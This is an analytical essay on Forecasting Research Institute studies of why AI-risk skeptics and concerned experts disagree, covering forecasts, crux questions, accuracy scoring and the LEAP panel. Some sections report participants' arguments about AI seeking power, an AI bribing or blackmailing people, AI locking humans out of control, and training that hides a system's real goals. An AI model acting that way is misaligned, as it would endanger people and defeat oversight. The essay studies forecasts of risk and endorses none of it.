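The comparison favors the interview questions more than it appears to. Popular questions on these sites are often interesting for their own sake, and nobody had designed them to predict extinction, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. The way FRI selected questions may also explain some of the interview questions' advantage. FRI chose many of them because the same eight superforecasters, or the experts' stand-ins, had rated them highly, but it chose the platform questions for their popularity. The two interview questions that FRI picked at random from the bottom half did no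 better than the leading platform questions. A fairer comparison would use the same ratings to select from a large set of platform questions, or from questions that forecasters had written to be informative.

Individual respondents also had a large influence. The question about AI locking people out averaged 3.55% of the maximum, mainly because it reached 25% for one superforecaster. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without this answer, the average would be about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues defend using the average on the grounds that an outlier in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one, but with eight people the outlier may also represent nobody else.

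The interviews did produce questions on subjects that the platforms neglected. An FRI staff member judged that existing platform questions fully or mostly covered only two of the 31 ideas about alignment. The study therefore provides reasonable evidence that asking experts leads to different questions, but weaker evidence that the interviews themselves make the questions more informative. It was also expensive, and experts were much less willing to rate questions than to suggest them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews with fewer questions, perhaps with help from language models or the public. In August 2024 they opened the ultimate question and four of the most informative indicators to public forecasting on Metaculus.

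#### Did the new questions explain the disagreement better?

The study does not show whether its questions would bring skeptics and concerned experts closer together. McCaslin and colleagues used VOD to help choose questions for the fuller survey, but their main results concern VOI, which does not measure whether two people's forecasts would converge.

The superforecasters' and experts' ratings offer some indirect evidence. Among questions resolving by 2030, both groups' top choice was the one about AI locking people out of control over their lives. They disagreed sharply about some others. The superforecasters thought it fairly informative whether experts would consider an extinction-level pathogen feasible and affordable, but the expert group ranked this question near the bottom. The experts' top question overall was whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI by 2070. It scored 14.7%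 of the maximum for them but only 0.37% for the superforecasters.

As in the 2023 study, skeptics favoured evidence of concrete harm and concerned experts cared more about alignment. This is not really an independent replication, because all eight superforecasters had taken part in the 2023 study and the experts came from its list of candidates.

The experts found questions resolving in 2040 or later far more informative than those resolving by 2030. The later questions averaged 5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.63% for the earlier ones. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.043) and held when any single question or respondent was removed. For the superforecasters, the corresponding averages were about 1.5% and 1.2%. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that the concerned experts' main uncertainties will still be unresolved in 2030. If so, better wording or more interviews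 would help only to a limited extent, and an important part of the disagreement could concern parameters that become observable too late for any 2030 question to capture.

The study also tested combinations of events, which the 2023 project had not done. Seven superforecasters considered all sixteen combinations of whether four events would happen, two by 2030 and two by 2050. The events were AI locking people out of control over their lives, extinction-level pathogens becoming feasible, developers shutting down a power-seeking AI, and AI accidentally killing more than a million people without an effective global response. If all four happened, the superforecasters' average probability of extinction would be 10.7 times as high, or about 10%. If none did, it would fall to about 0.3 times its starting value. A series of disasters could therefore bring this group's average fairly close to the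 experts' current one.

The skeptics' average at the start of this exercise was 0.94%, nearly four times the 0.25% they had given in July 2023. Two people accounted for the rise, and the other five had not changed their forecasts. One of the two had gone from 0.1% to 0.4%, and the other from 1% to 4.2%, which was almost two-thirds of the sum of the group's forecasts. Both changes came within a year, before any of the 2030 questions was due to resolve. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in the intervening months, or thinking through the scenarios, may have changed the two skeptics' minds.

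## What the 2023 participants expected after 2030, and what they counted as evidence

The 2030 questions explained little of the gap between skeptics and concerned researchers, so much of it may come from what the two groups expected later in the century, or from how they reasoned. At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups how likely various outcomes were by 2100, by 2200 and over the next thousand years, and when AI would replace humans as the main force in the world.

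In the survey, "powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. It would count as having arrived when more than 60% of a standing panel of US economists agreed that it had. The median skeptic gave this a 90% chance of happening by 2100, slightly higher than the median concerned participant's 88%.

The two groups disagreed about what would happen after 2030. FRI asked when participants would agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future", and that its power over people matched or exceeded the power people held over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics.

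The second date is very imprecise. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never" and one gave no answer, leaving seven dates, so one or two different answers might have moved the median by a century or more. The question is also hard to interpret. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would have displaced humans if people deferred to AI advisers that served them well, slowly turned themselves into AIs, or carefully chose AI successors. Some participants didn't think displacement would necessarily be bad. But the skeptics' other answers also put most of AI's dramatic effects far in the future, so the wording probably doesn't explain a gap of four centuries.

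### Why the skeptics expected a long delay

FRI looked for the skeptics' reasons in their written rationales and in follow-up calls with three of them. One reason was that the last 5% of tasks might matter a great deal. Self-driving cars can handle most driving but still struggle with a "long tail" of unusual situations. Similarly, an AI that does nearly all cognitive work could still depend on people for the rest.

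Skeptics also pointed to robotics, citing Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning is often easier to build into machines than physical skills that people take for granted. An AI would need such skills to gain control of physical resources, and several skeptics did not expect robots to be good enough by 2100. Some also thought that useful training data might run out. Two said they would change their views on AI progress if systems could learn from sensory data much as humans do.

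Skeptics also expected people to be slow to adopt AI. Ash argued that any new technology in wide use by 2030 should already have had a consumer market in 2023. James said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. People might also decide not to use powerful AI, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being in wide use, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

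The concerned group replied to most of this. Quentin pointed out that an AI without robots could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it, and could do a lot through computers alone. Ume thought clever combinations of existing methods, with more computing power, would be enough to produce superintelligence. Several others expected human-level AI to speed up AI research.

Kim, a skeptic, challenged this last idea on the project's forum, arguing that trucks carry truck parts and computer chips help engineers design better chips, but neither feedback loop has led to explosive growth. Kim also doubted that a shortage of talent was holding AI research back, since rich companies could hire many more clever people and chose not to. Xander, from the concerned group, replied that the supply of inventors had been the main limit on economic growth throughout history. Xander argued that companies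 struggle to find and train talented researchers, but could copy an AI researcher instantly and run it cheaply. Dean, another skeptic, answered that the copies would need data centres and chip factories, which take years to build.

This part of the dispute fits the parameter reading well. All three accepted that AI would help with AI research, but they disagreed about which shortage would slow that research. Someone could measure which shortage does so, though perhaps not before the answer is already obvious.

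### The world in 2100

The survey divided the possible outcomes by 2100 into categories that did not overlap. It measured well-being by the median country's score in the World Happiness Report, which runs from 0 to 10 and stood at about 5.7 for 2020–2022. These were the groups' medians, leaving out a small "other" category:

| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| People use powerful AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
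| Powerful AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% |
| AI, or people using it, at least halves the population without extinction | 1% | 5% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being above 8 | 13.5% | 38% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being from 4 to 8 | 25.5% | 10% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being below 4, mainly through human misuse | 4% | 2% |
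| Powerful AI in use, well-being below 4, mainly through AI itself | 2.5% | 1% |
| Powerful AI exists but is not in wide use | 20.4% | 4% |
| No powerful AI | 10% | 12% |

The two groups disagreed most, by far, about extinction that people did not intend. The concerned group's median probability that AI would deliberately kill everyone was about 800 times the skeptics'. Its median probability that people would use AI to cause extinction was about 18 times the skeptics'.

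The concerned group also gave the best outcome, a world with powerful AI and very high well-being, a median probability nearly three times the skeptics', so general pessimism does not explain its forecasts. Its members mostly expected AI to turn out either extremely well or extremely badly. The skeptics gave more weight to a world about as happy as today's, or one where people had powerful AI but made little use of it.

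In their rationales and calls, skeptics described several such futures. AI might remain a tool and affect the world about as much as the internet has. It might act on its own but stay under the control of people or other AIs, or it might gradually merge with humans. Some skeptics expected a major collapse followed by recovery, after which people would control AI or stop developing it.

### Bad outcomes over a thousand years

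FRI also asked about a cluster of bad outcomes over longer periods. The cluster consisted of the three kinds of extinction in the table, the halving of the population, and the two outcomes in which well-being falls below 4.

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

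Subtracting the last row from 100% gives the chances of severe harm reported in the study's abstract, 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. The groups nearly agree on this question, but it is different from the one that divided them.

The cluster is much broader than extinction, and the two groups put most of the probability on different outcomes within it. The skeptics' medians for its six parts by 2100 add up to about 7.6%, of which 6.5 points come from low well-being and less than a tenth of a point from extinction. For the concerned group, extinction makes up about two-thirds of the equivalent total. A skeptic worried about a global surveillance state and a concerned researcher worried about everyone dying could both say 30% for different reasons. FRI asked about later centuries only for the cluster as a whole, so nobody can tell how much of the skeptics' 30% is extinction.

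The totals are also approximate. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of escaping all these outcomes was 70%, higher than about three-quarters of the concerned group's answers. That leaves 30%, but the skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to nearly 40%, because medians of separate answers need not be consistent.

The skeptics expected a risk of about a tenth of a percentage point a year until 2200, falling after that. The concerned group put nearly all its risk before 2100 and thought that humanity would be fairly safe if it survived that long. During the project, Pascal, a member of the concerned group, guessed that his side saw an unusually dangerous century while skeptics expected the risk to stay relatively constant for several centuries. Blake, a skeptic who gave a 0.2% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, mentioned a 4% forecast on another platform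 for extinction by 2200, though that question may have covered other causes too.

Few skeptics found their own estimates reassuring. Gus said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Blake thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity the same way they would to a 25% chance.

### Very fast growth by 2070

The one crux question that extended beyond 2030 was whether world output in any year up to 2070 would be more than 15% above its previous annual peak. The median skeptic gave this a 2% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 43%. The highest skeptic forecast was 11.2% and the lowest concerned forecast was 15%, so the groups did not overlap.

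For the concerned group, the question was more informative than any that resolved by 2030. Its value of information was about 9% of the maximum for the median concerned participant, but only 0.02% for the median skeptic. The question was also one of the strongest divergent cruxes, with a median VOD of −5.34% of the maximum.

Participants disagreed about whether such growth would be a bad sign. Six of the eleven concerned participants said it would lower their forecast of catastrophe, and five said it would raise theirs. Among the skeptics, five would raise their forecasts, two would lower them, and four would not change them. Flint, one of those four, expected any extinction to come from badly misaligned AI and saw no clear link between misalignment and growth.

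Vincent and Stella, both from the concerned group, would move their estimates in opposite directions if the growth occurred. Vincent thought that economically useful AI and AI capable of ending the world would have a lot in common, and would go from 30% to 60%. Stella would go from 10% to 1%. She thought such growth would show that people had learned to control very capable systems, and found it contrived to suppose that the same methods would fail on later ones.

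If the growth did not occur during that half-century, Vincent's forecast would halve to 13.9% and Stella's would double to 19.8%. This helps explain why the question increases disagreement between the camps. Skeptics think the growth is very unlikely, so FRI's combined probability is low, and the six concerned participants who would find the growth reassuring should not expect to see it.

Some of the confusion came from a clause in the question that excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. Stella noticed that a yes therefore already implied a good deal of control. Participants who missed the clause were answering a different question. Xander made the related point that a year of such growth would be somewhat reassuring, because it would mean that very advanced AI had arrived and had not yet killed everyone.

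### Would advanced AI acquire goals that lead to extinction?

Rosenberg and colleagues think much of the disagreement is about what a capable AI would try to do. The skeptics mainly argued that an AI could have an enormous range of goals, very few of which require killing everyone. They accepted that dangerous goals were possible, but wanted a reason to think them likely. Gus put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and suspected that some other skeptics would find this high. Blake compared humans to cockroaches, which people kill in their homes but have never tried to drive extinct.

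The concerned group replied that an AI could kill people without hating them. They argued that it would seek resources whatever its goal, an idea called instrumental convergence, and that humans use resources and might build a competing AI. It could also kill everyone as a side effect of using the Earth for something else. Skeptics generally granted that instrumental convergence was possible, but said that nobody had demonstrated it in practice. Some added that deception and violence have serious downsides, and that an AI trained on human data would probably pick up human values. Stella doubted that it would pick up those values, because a system can imitate human behaviour in training without sharing the thinking behind it, and may then behave differently in new situations.

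The most technical exchange was between Eve, a skeptic, and Wesley. Eve relied on an essay by Andrei Plakhov, an engineer at the Russian technology company Yandex. The essay discusses the story of an AI that is told to make as many paper clips as possible and turns the planet into them. Plakhov argued that no engineer would set such a goal. He said a real system would aim to make plenty of paper clips within a limited time and budget, and its reward would level off, so it would gain nothing by seizing the planet. In his view, such a machine might steal or ignore safety rules, but it wouldn't end the world.

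Wesley answered that few researchers who worry about AI still hold the view Plakhov was attacking. He said they fear that AI will understand what people want and not care. He also cited a mathematical paper that found that a tendency to seek power does not depend on unlimited goals and also applies to systems that settle for "good enough". Eve thought the paper showed only that AI systems find shortcuts, a familiar problem that makes them perform worse.

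Eve's argument works against the simplest version of the paper-clip story, but it is less convincing as a general reassurance because it depends on engineers setting sensible limits every time. Stella made this objection on another thread, arguing that somebody will eventually build a highly intelligent system with an unlimited goal, and that safe systems will help only if they can stop it. But Wesley's paper does not show that power-seeking would go as far as extinction, and he acknowledged that it was not a general proof of AI risk. He thought the most interesting disagreement was whether the small-scale misbehaviour that both sides expected would differ in kind, or only in degree, from misbehaviour that ends with humans losing control.

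Flint and Pascal came closer to a shared test. Flint thought extinction very unlikely because an AI would have to regard people as worth "maximum persistent effort" to eliminate. Pascal asked whether it would matter if eliminating them took less than 0.1% of the AI's resources. Flint said it would, and Pascal said he would change his own view if he became convinced that the task would always be difficult. Pascal then considered how large the world economy might become. If output grew by 15% a year for thirty years, it would end up about 66 times as large, and he doubted that AI could then cause extinction with so small a share of its resources unless it had some radically new technology. At 30% a year, output would grow more than 2,000-fold, and he thought AI fairly likely to be able to do it. Evidence about the share of resources required would change both their views, but no question resolving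 by 2030 could measure that share.

Kim also argued, against the concerned side, that an AI powerful enough to exterminate humanity would have little to fear from humans, while one that felt threatened by them would be more likely to fail if it tried to exterminate them.

### Differences in reasoning

FRI also noticed differences in how the two groups reasoned. It drew on participants' rationales, forum posts, recorded calls and a survey at the end of the project, and illustrated each pattern with quotations. A detailed analysis was beyond the project's scope. FRI did not measure the differences systematically or test whether the same people would reason the same way about other subjects. The patterns are therefore plausible descriptions by researchers who watched the debate closely, but they may not hold for every member of a group.

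Skeptics tended to say that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and three of them named this as their main disagreement with the concerned group. Many concerned participants thought survival itself would require many things to go right. Teshi, a concerned participant, called these ways of thinking "default-success" and "default-failure".

The choice can greatly change the estimate. Suppose a forecaster lists four unfamiliar conditions and gives each a 50% chance, provided the earlier ones are met. If extinction requires all four, its probability is about 6%. If survival requires all four, the probability of extinction is about 94%. A consistent forecaster should reach the same answer from either direction, so each camp could check its estimate by working through the other's list. Teshi's distinction shows how two careful people can multiply reasonable-looking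 numbers and reach opposite extremes, but it does not show which list is better.

The groups also started from different precedents. The skeptics started from how slowly things usually change, and the concerned group from the arrival of a more intelligent species. Both agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would end hundreds of thousands of years of human survival, or that humans would keep surviving alongside something smarter than themselves.

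In a call with Blake, Wesley compared humanity to a driver whose accelerator has jammed. The driver is still steering and hasn't crashed, but this is little comfort while the car keeps going faster. Blake partly accepted the comparison, but said that predicting extinction by 2100 was like predicting a crash between mile markers 1 and 1.1. Blake found it suspicious that the dangerous period would match a human lifetime.

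Wesley then proposed a thought experiment in which aliens far more intelligent than humans arrived on Earth and wanted a different atmosphere. If Blake still expected humanity to survive, the two disagreed about how hard people are to kill. Otherwise, they agreed about the precedent but disagreed about whether, or how soon, AI would resemble the aliens.

Rosenberg and colleagues report that concerned participants thought past frequencies were a poor guide to something as new as advanced AI. But the concerned group used past frequencies too, choosing different precedents, such as the extinctions that followed the spread of humans. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning that this record was less bleak than they had thought.

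Finally, the groups disagreed about how far to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Blake said that the world is usually too complex for such theories, and cited fears about overpopulation, Halley's Comet and the Y2K bug, which had sounded well reasoned to many people at the time. Gus distrusted thought experiments after discussing many of them at college. These attitudes fit the skeptics' preference for real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and both sides' tendency to trust a change of mind only when it came from their own kind of expert.

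Wesley disputed that the case for concern was long or complicated. He said that people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, that they are making progress, and that they don't know how to control what it would want. This is still a chain of claims, several of which the skeptics disputed. But it suggests that the camps disagreed partly about how many steps the argument has, and partly about how much to trust arguments with many steps.

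Skeptics also put more weight on how people would respond. Blake thought forecasters should study humanity's weaknesses at least as closely as technical progress in AI. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a short summary of its 2024 interview with Ezra Karger, includes different views of humanity's ability to coordinate and regulate AI among the reasons for disagreement, and says that skeptics see the world as more resilient. Karger helped write the FRI study, so his account draws on much the same evidence and is not independent confirmation.

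FRI does not know why the groups reasoned differently. It suggests some combination of knowledge about AI, professional training, personality and social incentives. The skeptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, which might mean they were more conscientious. But nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, who were already used to working carefully on forecasting questions. Some early reviewers of the study guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. FRI did not report personality tests for either group.

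## 2025: scoring the tournament's short-term forecasts

Showing whether the skeptics or the concerned group had the better habits of reasoning takes questions with known answers, so eight weeks of debate could not do it. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) scored the first batch, the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. These questions covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. More than three-quarters of the tournament's questions were still open, by FRI's count of 172, which apparently treats each date or part of the 59 main questions separately.

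The scores are for the superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament, not the two groups of eleven from 2023. They are still relevant to the later dispute because all the skeptics had taken part in the tournament.

### Accuracy across all fields

Superforecasters and experts did about equally well. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which is the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th if scores follow a bell curve. The difference was not statistically significant. With 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, chance alone would commonly produce a gap of about 0.15 standard deviations, and a larger one for experts answering only in their own fields, since there were fewer of them.

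A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly the 3rd percentile. So some kind of knowledge or care helped on these questions.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. FRI attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts did better than individuals by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that it also beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

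The success of the no-change rule is a reason not to read too much into these scores. The rule also implies that AI will not cause a catastrophe by 2100, and it would score perfectly on that question until a catastrophe occurred. A forecaster who expects most things to stay the same will do well over three fairly ordinary years, whether or not she is right about AI risk over the rest of the century.

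### The AI questions

AI progress was where both groups went most clearly wrong in the direction of caution. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened on the three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on Massive Multitask Language Understanding (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
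| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters underestimated progress more than the experts did on all four questions. The experts gave the QuALITY result a 43.5% chance, so that forecast was hardly a miss, but the Olympiad result surprised them too.

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters gave it. This favours the experts' view of AI progress, but by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 that multiplying the ratios would give. Multiplying them assumes that the four outcomes are independent, and they are far from it, because language models improved faster than people expected and this probably explains most of each result. Together, the four questions are stronger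 evidence than one question but much weaker evidence than four independent ones. The small number of AI experts also makes the ratios themselves imprecise.

The experts may have done better because they gave more probability to surprising results, even though the two groups' median forecasts for the same three benchmarks in 2030 had been close. If so, comparing medians in 2022 made the groups look more alike than they were.

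Forecasts of spending on AI fit the same pattern. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's figures with estimates from the research organisation Epoch. Superforecasters put the cost of the largest training runs at $35 million, while the experts and Epoch both put it at $60 million. The experts here came from several fields, because few AI specialists answered. Both groups expected spending to grow more slowly than Epoch estimated. The superforecasters' range was 6.4% to 11% a year and the experts' was 5.7% to 19.5%, compared with Epoch's 34% to 91.4%. Over eight years, growth of 11% a year slightly more than doubles spending, while growth of 34% multiplies it by about ten. Because Epoch's figures are estimates rather than outcomes, they show how far participants departed from the measured trend, not how wrong they were.

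Other forecasters have sometimes overestimated AI on almost the same test. A Metaculus question by elifland (2022), *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset*, concerned the harder part of QuALITY. The community forecast was 80.6, and the question resolved at 69.7 on 1 January 2025. However, only 36 people took part, and the result depended on somebody publishing a score for the best system.

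Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a different group, whose median forecasts for 2025 were roughly right on two of five benchmarks and fairly close on two more. On the fifth, a set of cybersecurity tasks called Cybench, the median was 20 percentage points too low. Based on a few dozen written explanations, Epoch AI guesses that some forecasters failed to extend existing trends, a mistake that a mechanical trend rule avoids, and that others expected laboratories to be reluctant to publish high scores.

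### Errors in the other direction

Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute gives median forecasts of $4.50 for superforecasters and $3.50 for experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts.

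The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which over three years helped their accuracy on AI and hurt it on climate. Different specialists answered the two sets of questions, so their higher expectations need not reflect a shared way of reasoning, and people who work on a technology may simply be hopeful about it. But the superforecasters' lower expectations look like a general policy. An argument that the AI results discredit reasoning from slow historical change would need to explain why that reasoning worked better for hydrogen.

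### Were accurate forecasters more or less worried?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) compared each participant's accuracy on questions about 2022 to 2025 with their forecasts of various risks by 2100. It also sorted participants into quarters by accuracy and compared the quarters' median forecasts. FRI reports that the correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of long-run risk were all close to zero and that none was statistically significant.

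A correlation near zero can mean that no relationship exists or that the test was too weak to find one. By a standard power calculation, a test with all 169 participants would have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.21. With only the 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts who forecast extinction from AI, it would have the same chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.26. At those correlations, accuracy would account for only 5% to 7% of the variation in the risk forecasts, so the result makes a strong relationship unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

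That calculation assumes the accuracy scores measure skill perfectly, but they also depend heavily on luck, because there were only 38 questions, their outcomes were linked, and many participants probably skipped some. If luck accounted for half of the variation in the scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would appear as about 0.21.

The most and least worried participants had made similar short-run forecasts, so even a perfect measure of accuracy or a larger sample could not have separated them.

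The result weakens one argument for the skeptics. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023 that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts were less worried. If that was because better judges worry less, the participants who best predicted real events should also have been less worried, and they were not noticeably so. This favours the other explanation, that participants projected their own views onto others, but the scores are too noisy to rule out the first.

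One could object that only accuracy on the AI questions should count when the subject is AI. The forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 support this, since specialists had an advantage on nuclear proliferation but not on borders. On the AI questions, the experts were more accurate and more worried, so a test limited to those questions might well favour the worried side.

The effect on a neutral observer would be modest. If she initially trusts the two groups equally on extinction from AI by 2100, averaging their medians of 3% and 0.38% gives her a forecast of 1.7%. If she then counts the AI results as 3-to-1 evidence for the experts, her forecast rises to 2.3%. Even the inflated figure of 65 to 1 would raise it only to just under 3%, because a weighted average of the two medians can't exceed the higher one. These calculations also assume that the group that is better at judging AI progress is better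 by the same amount at judging what AI will do to people.

### From three years to seventy-eight

Almost no data support that assumption. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* acknowledges that nobody had evaluated superforecasters over such long periods. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* looks at attempts to measure how accuracy declines over longer time horizons, using records from public forecasting sites, but finds too many confounding factors to draw a confident conclusion. One difficulty is that people ask different questions about next month and about the next decade, so differences in scores may reflect the questions more than the time horizon.

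Even if forecasters had a good record over decades, their forecasts of extinction would be hard to judge. Both groups thought AI was extremely unlikely to cause extinction before 2030, so its absence by 2025 is practically no evidence of which group was right. All the useful evidence has to come from intermediate events, and those help only to the extent that we know how they relate to extinction. FRI hopes to learn more from the questions that resolve in 2030, when it can compare short-run accuracy with accuracy over five to eight years.

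### Should a surprised forecaster raise her estimate?

Many people who worry about AI think the superforecasters should have become more worried after their errors. If AI reaches each level of ability sooner than expected, dangerous systems will arrive sooner, leaving less time to learn how to control them. The tournament's questions support the first step of this argument. Some supplied inputs for a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which uses trends in hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency to estimate when transformative AI will become affordable. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that superforecasters differed substantially from Cotra on all three. In a model like this, anyone who underestimates spending will also expect transformative AI too late.

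The skeptics can reply that the main disagreement was never about how capable AI would become. In 2023, the median skeptic and the median concerned participant thought powerful AI by 2100 was about equally likely. The tournament's superforecasters gave extinction a much lower probability than the experts did, even when they assumed that AGI would exist by 2070.

Bayes' rule shows what the two sides are arguing about. A superforecaster with the group's median views starts at 0.38% for extinction by 2100 and gives a 2.3% chance to Olympiad gold by 2025. After the gold, her forecast should be

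0.38% × P(gold by 2025 given extinction by 2100) / 2.3%

How far her forecast should move depends on the middle term. If she thinks that worlds ending in extinction are mostly worlds where AI advances very quickly, she might put that term at 10%, and her forecast would rise to about 1.7%. If she thinks extinction would depend mainly on AI systems' goals and people's responses decades later, she might put it at 3%, and her forecast would rise only to 0.5%. To reach the experts' forecast of 3%, she would have to put the middle term at about 18%. The numbers are illustrative, because the medians come from different people, but in this example a forecaster can be badly surprised and still have little reason to become much more worried. She should raise her forecast at least a little unless she thinks fast progress is no more likely in worlds where AI destroys humanity than in other worlds.

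The reply is weaker on timing. In 2023, the median skeptic did not expect AI to displace humans as the main force in the world until 2450, and a low forecast for 2100 rests partly on delays like that. The Olympiad gold took three years, not the thirteen implied by the superforecasters' median date of 2035. Moving the skeptics' date forward by the same ten years would only bring it to 2440, but shortening their whole wait in the same proportion would bring it to around 2120. That is close enough to 2100 that a substantial part of the risk they expect after 2100 might fall within this century. This is a very large extrapolation from one mathematics contest, and the skeptics expected much of the delay to come from robotics and slow adoption, which the resolved AI benchmarks did not measure.

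## 2025–2026: new forecasts, and the 2030 questions so far

The tournament's forecasts were already three years old when FRI scored them. To follow expert opinion more closely, FRI started a panel in June 2025 that answers new forecasting questions every month, and plans to run it for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, known as LEAP, and its first three rounds of questions, or waves.

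### Who is on the panel

LEAP began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. According to *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's announcement of the project, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

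FRI's 80 experts in 2022 covered every kind of catastrophe, and FRI recruited some of them by advertising on a forum for effective altruists. LEAP's experts all know about AI or its effects, and FRI approached most of them itself, using lists of much-cited researchers, authors of highly rated conference papers, leading economists, staff at well-funded AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. This method should attract fewer people who join because they already worry about extinction. Self-selection could still be substantial, since only 280 of the 4,013 people on the lists (7%) had completed a survey. FRI gives more weight to the kinds of people who responded least, and this hardly changes the main results. But weighting can only correct for characteristics that FRI recorded, and FRI did not know how worried the non-respondents were.

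LEAP's panellists answer surveys but don't debate, so LEAP can't show whether people persuade one another. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. FRI ties part of the panellists' pay to accuracy. Because LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, it can separate changes of mind from changes in who is on the panel, which was difficult in 2022 because people dropped out.

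Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most of the early questions, and where they differed, experts expected somewhat more progress. The four kinds of expert differed even less. FRI compared them in pairs on every suitable question, and only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. Individuals still disagreed a great deal. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts to differences between people, and the rest to each person's own uncertainty. Profession is therefore a poor predictor of what someone expects from AI, just as it was in 2022 of how much they feared it.

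### When the panel expects AGI

In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, FRI asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). To meet its demanding definition, a system had to be on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. AGI would count as having arrived when more than half of the panel agreed that it existed.

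The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median AGI dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both dates assume AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. Someone who held the experts' median views would therefore give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%). On the same assumption, the experts gave a 75% chance by 2065, which is 60% overall. Their unconditional forecast would pass 50% sometime in the late 2050s, several years after the 2050 date people are likely to quote.

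The same arithmetic gives the superforecasters a little over 40% by 2050. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters gave AGI about a 20% chance by that year. The definitions and many of the forecasters differ, but a doubling in less than four years suggests that superforecasters now expect AGI considerably sooner. We can't yet check this within LEAP because FRI has published no earlier median for this question.

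FRI repeated a question it had asked nine months earlier, in the first wave, about how much AI would have changed society by 2040. Panellists spread their probabilities over a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the superforecasters moved further, the gap between the groups fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, without any discussion between them.

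Most panellists had changed their forecasts little. About 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. Over those months, almost as many panellists apparently came to think that AI would matter less than they had expected as came to think it would matter more.

### Where AI progress outran the forecasts

The clearest miss came in the fourth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) survey, in November and December 2025. FRI asked how well the best AI system would do on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast a score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially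 underestimating progress on such tests.

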